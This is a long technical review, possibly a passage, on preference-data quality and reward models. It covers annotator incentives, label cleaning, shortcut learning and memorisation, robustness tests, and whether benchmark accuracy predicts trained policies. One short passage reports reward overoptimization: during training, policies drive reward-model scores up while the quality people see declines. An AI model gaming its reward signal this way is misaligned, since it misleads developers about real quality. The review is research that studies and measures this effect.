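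The proposed payment scheme adds a bonus to the base rate for annotators who pass the checks. With a fixed pass mark, annotators who know they will pass can reduce their effort until they only just do so. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality, calculating how much a company loses under each because it cannot observe effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss by slightly more than half with a bonus and by three quarters with proportional pay.

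*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes having annotators label the same pairs twice and checking them against themselves instead of against an expert. This makes carelessness easier to detect. Suppose a careful annotator matches an expert on 75% of pairs and repeats 90% of their own choices. If they start tossing a coin for half of their labels, their match with the expert falls by 12.5 points, to 62.5%. Their self-agreement falls by 30 points, to 60%, because the 90% rate applies only to pairs they judged carefully both times (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5).

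Known-answer pairs are deliberately easy, so they show whether annotators are attentive but not whether they judge difficult pairs well. If the reward model that selects the pairs shares a mistake with the annotators, such as favouring confident but false answers, the checks will reward annotators for making that mistake. The experiment compared types of check, not methods of payment, so it doesn't show that bonuses produce better labels.

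### Weighting labels during training

Developers can give suspect pairs less weight instead of removing them, as Huang, Zong and colleagues propose in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). They argue that standard methods such as DPO make models overfit to inconsistent labels by treating pairs with high disagreement the same as unanimous ones. When each pair has only one label, disagreement can't be measured, so the weight has to be based on something else, such as a model's predictions.

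The standard loss gives more weight to labels the model considers unlikely, whereas a developer would want wrong labels to have less weight. A pair's weight in the update to the score difference is 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the recorded label. A label the model considers 90% likely has a weight of 0.1, and one it considers 5% likely has a weight of 0.95. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a loss, Hölder-DPO, that prevents severe label noise from changing the trained model. The method also uses the trained model to estimate which data are clean.

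A simple way to get a similar effect is to multiply each pair's pull by P, which reduces it to 0.09 for the likely label and 0.05 for the unlikely one. But an unlikely label may be correct. If the model misjudges a rare kind of question, this method reduces the influence of the examples that could correct it.

### Whether cleaning helps

The broadest comparison of cleaning methods is PrefCleanBench, from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 methods to four datasets, trained Llama3-8B on each version with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, but only figures in the same column are comparable:

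| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: reverse label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
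| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases (13 methods on each of four datasets). Only one method helped on every dataset, which was removing pairs whose labels most of the six reward models disagreed with.

Reversing labels was especially risky, and did better than leaving the data uncleaned in only 3 of 20 cases. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Reversing the label does not fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

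The successful method also raised the score with other training algorithms, in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it raised the score in all eight combinations of model and dataset for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Cleaning may help less with those two datasets.

Label quality does not easily explain some of the results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models opposed halved the score, yet removing a larger set that included those pairs raised it by a third. Random variation between training runs may be large, and Yeh and Li give only one figure for each combination. They conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but they tested only one method at several levels. With that method, the best amount was 30% for HH-RLHF, 20% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% for HelpSteer2,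 while every amount tested on UltraFeedback lowered the score.

The scoring also favours committee methods, because a reward model is likely to give a high score to a policy trained on data that other reward models selected. GPT-4o also compared 200 responses from each model trained on cleaned data with those from the original model. The benchmark reports the combined share of wins and ties, which exceeds 50% even for two equally good models if some comparisons are ties. The PKU-SafeRLHF model that scored 3.18 still had a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

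The evidence that cleaning helps models predict human choices is weaker. Yeh and colleagues reversed labels that no reward model agreed with and removed harmlessness pairs with low agreement. Accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but they seem to have tested each model on its own version of the dataset. Cleaning a test set removes difficult and contrary labels, so accuracy would rise even if the model had not improved.

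Song and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they also used the original test labels. Training on the uncleaned data gave 68.45% accuracy, and correcting or deleting the confirmed contradictions gave 68.96%. The gain is about 44 of 8,535 test pairs, based on one full training run for each version of the data. If wrong labels act like random swaps, a small gain is expected, because the cleaning changed only about 2.4% of the training pairs.

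They report larger gains of 3.5 and 3.1 points on test pairs whose labels they had corrected, but these gains amount to only five of 142 pairs and three of 97. They also resumed training five times from a shared, partly trained model. Every run on corrected data scored higher on the corrected test pairs than every run on uncleaned data.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that these comparisons cannot show how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it discards, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. They call for a benchmark with partly verified labels. People would need to reread about 480 randomly chosen pairs to estimate an error rate of 13% to within three percentage points. If several people reviewed each pair, they could also separate clear mistakes from minority views.

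## What a reward model learns from one dataset that fails on another

A reward model can fail on a new dataset even if every label it learned from was correct. Labels don't include the reasons for people's choices, so the model may learn to predict those choices from a shortcut, a feature that correlates with preference in one dataset but isn't the reason for it.

### How correct labels lead to a shortcut

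Suppose annotators always choose the response that answers the question more fully. They make no mistakes, they all agree, and they would make the same choices a month later. The fuller response is the longer one in 80% of pairs in the source dataset, but in only 40% of pairs in the target dataset, where many responses contain padding.

A reward model can measure length exactly, but judging fullness is harder. Say it recognises the fuller response in 75% of pairs, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. Training on the source then pushes it to weigh each clue by the logarithm of the clue's odds of being right:

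weight of fullness = log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

weight of length = log(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

Length has the larger weight, so it settles every pair on which the clues disagree:

| Basis for the score | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fullness alone | 75% | 75% |
| Fullness and length, weighted as above | 80% | 40% |

A developer who compared these two models on held-out source pairs would pick the one that does worse than guessing on the target.

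Checks on label quality would not reveal the problem, because the labels contain no errors and agreement and consistency are both 100%. More pairs of the same kind would help only if the model got better at recognising fullness. Pairs in which the shorter response is the fuller one would help more directly, because they break the link between length and preference.

Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on what people want. If annotators value detail, length partly reflects something they care about, but it is still a poor guide when responses are padded.

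### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for dataset-specific features in PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They wanted to separate the general rules a model learns from what it remembers about particular pairs. They took the same steps for each dataset:

1. Draw 25 overlapping training sets, so that each annotator's pairs appear in 20 of them and are missing from the other five.
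2. Train one reward model on each set.
3. For every pair, average the probability that the models give to the recorded choice, separately for the 20 that saw the pair and the five that did not.
4. Subtract the average for the five from the average for the 20. The result is the pair's counterfactual memorisation.
5. Test which features of the responses, annotators and source models predict that result.

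If the models give the recorded choice a probability of 0.90 when trained on the pair and 0.35 when not, memorisation is the difference, 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, memorisation is only 0.05, because the models could predict the choice from other pairs.

The base model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, including its length, politeness, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about annotators and source models, then trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these inputs. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation between pairs in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

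They then used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to predicted memorisation, where a larger number means more influence:

| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.45 | One model wrote them all |
| Strength of preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
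| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Traits of the annotator | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The reward models never saw the names of PRISM's 21 source models, but they could pick up differences in style, and they favoured much the same source models as the annotators did. When an annotator had preferred a response from a less popular source model, the reward models did much worse on pairs that were new to them but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on, apparently because they had memorised these exceptions.

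Favouring the style of stronger models is partly reasonable, since better models write better responses on average. Style becomes a shortcut when it counts for more than the quality of a good answer from a weaker model, and it may not help on a dataset with different source models. The source model's influence also seems to depend on other features, because by itself it explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for strength of preference.

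**Recruitment wave.** In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people, though their English and topics did not differ noticeably from those of other participants. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trait of this group through its prompts and choices.

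Noisy labels would produce the same result, because a model gives a low probability to an unpredictable label on a pair it has not seen and can raise that probability only by memorising the label. Repeated judgements of the same pairs by the second wave of annotators would show whether they were less consistent or applied a different standard.

**Compliance.** The models did better, on both seen and unseen pairs, when only the chosen response complied with the request. They did much worse when only the chosen response refused. A model with this tendency would do poorly on a dataset that rewards refusals, as SteamSHP-XL did on Anthropic Harmless.

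Strong preferences greatly raised the models' confidence on pairs they had seen but did little for unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal model would learn clear cases as general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. For PRISM, however, some of the effect was bound to appear because they had built the annotator's strength of preference into the training loss. Strength of preference was also the main influence for Community Alignment, where they had not built it into the loss. But there they had to estimate it from prompts that several people had answered, and only about 2% of conversations began with a prompt supplied for that purpose.

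In PRISM, length and complexity contributed 0.36 to predictions for unseen pairs and 0.15 for seen ones. The models relied more on a preference for longer, more complex responses when they had not memorised the pair. The pairs they memorised most often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and ten training sets. Memorisation correlated strongly between the two model sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. They say this does not show what happens in models above ten billion parameters.

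They also trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. An ordinary reward model would therefore probably memorise less. With only five models to measure each unseen case, the estimates are also noisy. They did not test the models on other datasets, so the claim that these features would make transfer fail is an inference.

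### Checking a dataset before training

The easiest way to check for a shortcut is to count how often annotators chose the longer response in each dataset. Average lengths cannot replace this count because they don't show whether annotators usually chose the longer response in a pair.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear models to 50 features at once in each of two datasets. In SHP, which contains answers from Reddit, being longer and more detailed had one of the largest positive weights (0.170). In HH-RLHF, the largest positive weights were for educational content (0.283) and clearly separated sections (0.206).

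A researcher has to think of a feature before measuring it, unless software can find candidates. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated the search in three steps:

1. Convert the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features.
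2. Have GPT-5 look at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and features whose descriptions don't match are dropped.
3. Use logistic regression to test whether each remaining feature predicts the label, while holding the difference in length constant.

The regression is:

P(annotator chooses A) = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

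Here α is a constant, and β and γ are the weights the regression estimates. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which raises a 50% chance of winning to about 60%.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features achieved about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of them had large effects on how often a response won:

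| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |

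Users of LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, penalised refusals, whereas Anthropic's annotators penalised help with dangerous requests. Other features also had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect in PRISM.

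The sustainability result looks like a shortcut. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Annotators could reasonably reject every response that raised it needlessly, and a reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where the user had asked about it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

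Such an analysis can also identify the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model with three billion parameters. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Users may have wanted the chatbot to comply, so the original labels weren't necessarily mistakes, and reversing them replaced the users' standard with a safer one.

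These features are correlations, and they depend on the method. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the autoencoder with a different language model and had trouble reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found were nearly identical to one another. The original features do have some independent support. When Community Alignment annotators explained a choice in writing, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

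### Testing a trained model

A dataset analysis shows which shortcuts are available, but not which ones a model uses. One test is to split the model's accuracy by whether the chosen response was longer. Suppose a model scores 85% where it was longer and 42% where it was shorter. If annotators chose the longer response in 65% of source pairs, overall accuracy is 70%:

0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 42% ≈ 70%

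If they did so in 45% of target pairs, the same two rates predict a score of 61%, a drop of nine points. If the actual score on the target is below 61%, something other than the changed mix of lengths must have caused the rest of the drop.

The split does not prove that length is the cause, because longer responses may differ in other ways. Editing one feature at a time gives stronger evidence:

| Edit | Score from a sound model | Score from a model that uses presentation as a shortcut |
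|---|---|---|
| Add headings without changing the words | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Replace a correct date with a wrong one | Falls | Hardly changes |

A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass the first. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier studies that found both kinds of failure.

*reWordBench* (2025) applies edits that should leave the meaning, or at least the ranking of the responses, unchanged. The best models on RewardBench were all brittle under such edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the test, reports large drops in accuracy even after minor changes. Some of the edits are paraphrases by language models, which *reWordBench* acknowledges are not strictly guaranteed to keep the same meaning, so a changed score could occasionally be justified.

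Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, turned this kind of test into a training method. They used fixed rules to remove surface features, such as formatting and stock phrases, from the chosen response. They left the prompt and the rejected response alone and measured the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's:

sensitivity = average change in margin + penalty × share of edited versions that lose

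For example, if the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, the margin is 0.8. If removing the headings lowers the chosen response's score to 0.9, the margin becomes −0.3. The margin has changed by 1.1, and the preference has flipped. During training, each pair's weight is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1, so this pair would get the minimum.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench. In that benchmark's hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate presentation:

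| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, conventional | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, conventional | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The smaller conventional model scored below 50% on hard pairs, as expected of a model that relies on a shortcut. DynaCF raised its score to chance level, which removes the harm but doesn't show that the model can identify the better answer.

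Liu and colleagues got the best results when they recalculated sensitivity throughout training. When they calculated it only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below the conventional model's. At that stage, a reward model has not learned any preferences to test.

Part of DynaCF's gain may be unrelated to shortcuts. The published formula counts a flip whenever the edited response loses, even if the original was already losing. DynaCF therefore also gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label, including pairs with wrong labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the edits sometimes remove useful content and that they tested only chosen responses. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant, and annotators often disagree about formatting.

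### Scores from direct preference optimisation

Some ways of training reward models may transfer better than others. A language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can itself act as a reward model:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

Here β is a constant set before training. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with those of separate reward models trained on the same data. The separate model did better in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five kinds of distribution shift, DPO's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

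The results for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, include these six transfers, where Arena is an early release of LMArena data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | DPO scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Arena | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Arena | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| Arena | UltraFeedback | 66.2% | 67.0% |
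| Arena | HH-RLHF | 54.2% | 52.4% |

DPO did slightly better when the model moved from Arena to UltraFeedback or to Nectar, another dataset of chatbot responses. But the choice of method matters less than the choice of data. In these six cases, separate reward models had an average transfer gap of about 10 points, and using DPO added only 2.3 points.

DPO scoring assumes that a model's probability of writing a response is a good measure of the response's quality. Lin and colleagues cite a conjecture that learning to write good responses is harder than learning to tell them from bad ones, which could explain DPO's weaker transfer. Averaged over three training datasets, DPO's disadvantage was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, so it may be smaller still in today's larger models.

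### Models that reason before judging

A language model can also compare two responses in writing and then name the better one. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this. The model wrote several assessments of each pair, and the researchers checked each verdict against the label. They then used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that did not.

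After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning model and a conventional reward model both scored about 74% on that dataset. On RewardBench, the reasoning model scored 81.9%, up from 77.8% before training. Its largest advantage over conventional models was on safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best of them 81.8%.

Training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, produced a sharper contrast:

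| Model | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | About 94% | Below 50% | Shown only in a chart |
| Reasoning model, trained | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning model, untrained | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |

The conventional model was the most accurate on UltraInteract, the dataset it was trained on, but worse than guessing on other reasoning problems. It had probably learned to favor some feature of UltraInteract's correct solutions that led it to prefer wrong answers on those other problems, though Mahan and colleagues did not identify the feature.

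The method assumes that the language model is already a fair judge, and much of its success on new data may come from preserving that ability. Training on UltraInteract lowered its accuracy on non-reasoning tasks by three points.

The source of the reasoning also affects how well a judge transfers. Mahan and colleagues gave a model the correct labels, had it write justifications, and trained a judge on them. That judge did as well as the best reasoning model on the dataset it was trained on, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning also transferred poorly, scoring 70.5% on RewardBench. The researchers suggest that the judge learned to imitate unfamiliar reasoning on familiar pairs and could not reproduce it on new ones.

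Reasoning also takes more compute. The main results come from a majority vote over 32 assessments of each pair, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench for the model trained on UltraFeedback.

### Preserving what the language model already knows

A conventional reward model starts with a random scoring layer, and training that layer can distort the representations the language model learned earlier. Le and colleagues' ANCHOR penalises movement away from those representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, instead make the model keep practising text generation while it learns to score:

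total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The weight α sets the balance. In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the second loss trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a collection of several preference datasets, and tested it on two other sets of comparisons:

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
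|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Conventional | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text generation | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Conventional | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text generation | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were larger on new data than on Unified-Feedback, and larger still with fewer training pairs. Freezing the representations completely gave only 66.4% on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, so the model needs to adapt them.

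The method assumes that whatever helps a model write text also helps it judge unfamiliar text. This did not always hold: on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, Gemma-2B trained with the method on the larger dataset scored 65.2%, no better than the conventional model's 65.3%. Yang and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above ten billion parameters.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) used this method as a baseline and found a clearer failure. With English training labels and test pairs in Korean, Thai and Chinese, the method's accuracy averaged about 61%, one point below conventional training. With only ten labelled examples, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points.

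### Training for features that both datasets share

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, uses unlabelled responses from the target dataset. It adds two parts to the language model. One learns to score responses using the source dataset's labels, and the other, called a critic, learns to tell source text from target text. Training also adjusts the language model's representations to make the critic's task harder, which should leave the scoring part with features that both datasets share.

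The method has a mathematical justification:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × distance between source and target

K limits how quickly the score can change as the text changes, and the distance measures how far one set of text would have to move to match the other. Training on the source labels reduces the first term, and making the two sets harder for the critic to tell apart reduces the second.

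For the language test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% with English labels alone to 66.1% with DIAL. Reward models trained on labels in the target languages also averaged about 66%, so DIAL closed the transfer gap. This was a favourable test because the translations kept the same labels and changed little except the language.

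DIAL did less well when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained it on short fragments of student arguments and tested it on whole essays. The rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.508 to 0.556, slightly below the text-generation method's 0.562. A model trained on essay grades reached 0.855.

Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL on a task with a deliberate shortcut. The model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in one training set four of the five were always fruit. A conventional model could succeed there by learning "not fruit", and it did little better than guessing on other foods. DIAL usually learned the intended rule, but they describe a case in which it could still fail. If the source data has several fruits and one vegetable, and the target data has several vegetables and one fruit, the model can confuse the critic by representing fruits and vegetables alike while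 still relying on "not fruit".

The inequality also assumes that the same standard of quality applies to both datasets. If the source annotators prefer compliance and the target annotators prefer refusal, DIAL cannot detect the conflict, because it uses no target labels.

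## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better-trained language model

Developers want a reward model that helps them train a better language model, but few have the resources to train one with every candidate. They usually compare the candidates' accuracy on public benchmarks instead. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, left open whether its scores correlate with the results of training. Several groups have since tested this.

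### What a public benchmark measures

In a source-by-target table, researchers train every reward model themselves and change only the training dataset. On a public leaderboard, each developer chooses the training data, the base model and the settings. A high leaderboard score may therefore come from better preference data, a stronger base model or training data that overlaps with the test data.

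In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the base model by training reward models from different base models on the same mixture of two datasets. The best one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 72.8 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, and 73.3 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The training data mattered less. Reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored between 63.5 and 68.2 depending on the dataset.

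Training data often overlaps with the test. About 5,000 prompts in the training data for *Skywork-Reward* (2024) might also have occurred in RewardBench. When its developers removed the affected pairs and retrained, the scores rose, so overlap does not always inflate a result. Even the cleaned dataset shared runs of more than seven words or word pieces with 460 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Lambert calls this kind of search the usual check, and notes that training data can also contain near copies of test questions, such as the same mathematics problem with different numbers.

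Reward models can also score higher on a benchmark if they share its judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided some of RewardBench's labels, which helps reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### How RewardBench 2 and PPE build their items

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people had sent to chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%:

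| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the most common AI answer, and a researcher confirms it |
| Safety | 450 | It follows written rules on refusing, and a researcher confirms it |
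| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the others answer an altered version |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

For ties, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. The final score is the average of the six domain scores.

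*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of LMArena, who compared responses from 20 models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single language model, and the tests' own rules determine which are correct. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

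The votes resemble the target datasets in a transfer table because both record what people preferred. RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a reward model recognises correct or appropriate responses.

### Picking a response and training a policy

Best-of-N sampling is one of the two main ways developers use reward models. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This process does not change the language model.

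Policy training uses the reward model's scores to update the language model, which is called the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, makes responses that scored better than expected more likely, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to its starting point.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can pick different responses in best-of-four sampling. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D. One model ranks them B, A, C, D and the other ranks them A, B, D, C. Each gets five of the six pairs right, for a pairwise accuracy of 83%, but the first model picks B, the second-best response, while the other picks A, the best.

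Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow if a reward model gives the policy's responses very similar scores, even when it ranks them all correctly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can produce better results in the same training time.

A case with two responses shows why. If the policy writes the better one with probability p, and its score is higher by g, the push towards it is:

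push = p × (1 − p) × g

With p at 0.5 and g at 2, the push is 0.5. If g is only 0.02, the push falls to 0.005, although the ranking is still perfect. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix that, but not the weak push on a policy that writes the better response only 1% of the time, where a gap of 2 gives a push of about 0.02. With the same reward model, the push on the first policy is about 25 times as strong. Razin and colleagues likewise prove that a reward model that works well for one language model can fail with another.

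A benchmark's responses are fixed in advance, but a policy learns to write whatever scores well, which may be unlike anything in the benchmark. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model's score almost always keeps rising during training, while the quality that people see improves at first and then often declines. Best-of-N sampling can have the same problem, since a larger set of responses is more likely to include one with an undeservedly high score. On PPE's coding problems, many reward models chose worse responses when they had more to choose from.

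### Two experiments with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and 113 reward models each selected one response per prompt. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected responses, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

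They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for the strong models that developers use today.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy, in their base model and in the prompts they had learned from:

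| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

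The first eight strong matched reward models have benchmark scores from 68.5 down to 55.5, but the policies trained with them all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. A ninth reward model scored 49.8 and produced a policy that scored 60.2. Across all nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

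Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained language model's performance is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues deliberately made the weak reward models by training them on reversed preferences. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but it could not rank the good ones.

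The reward model's base model mattered more than its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data with the same settings. One was built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, as the policy was. It scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. The other was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored 72.6 on the benchmark, but its policy scored only 54.5, barely higher than before training.

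The three reward models with a different base were also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, where they judged responses from the same Tulu model. They could evidently recognise its good responses, so the problem must have arisen during training. Malik and colleagues did not find the cause, though the gap remained when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. All three used the same Llama base, so other mismatched pairs may behave differently.

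Another general benchmark would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97, and they also did not reflect the effect of the base model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy results.

A benchmark closer to the intended use may better predict how well the trained model performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with different reward models. The reward models' scores on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

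### Human votes on trained policies

Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the responses with nine reward models. For each reward model and prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a random place in the ranking as the rejected one. They trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the policies through LMArena.

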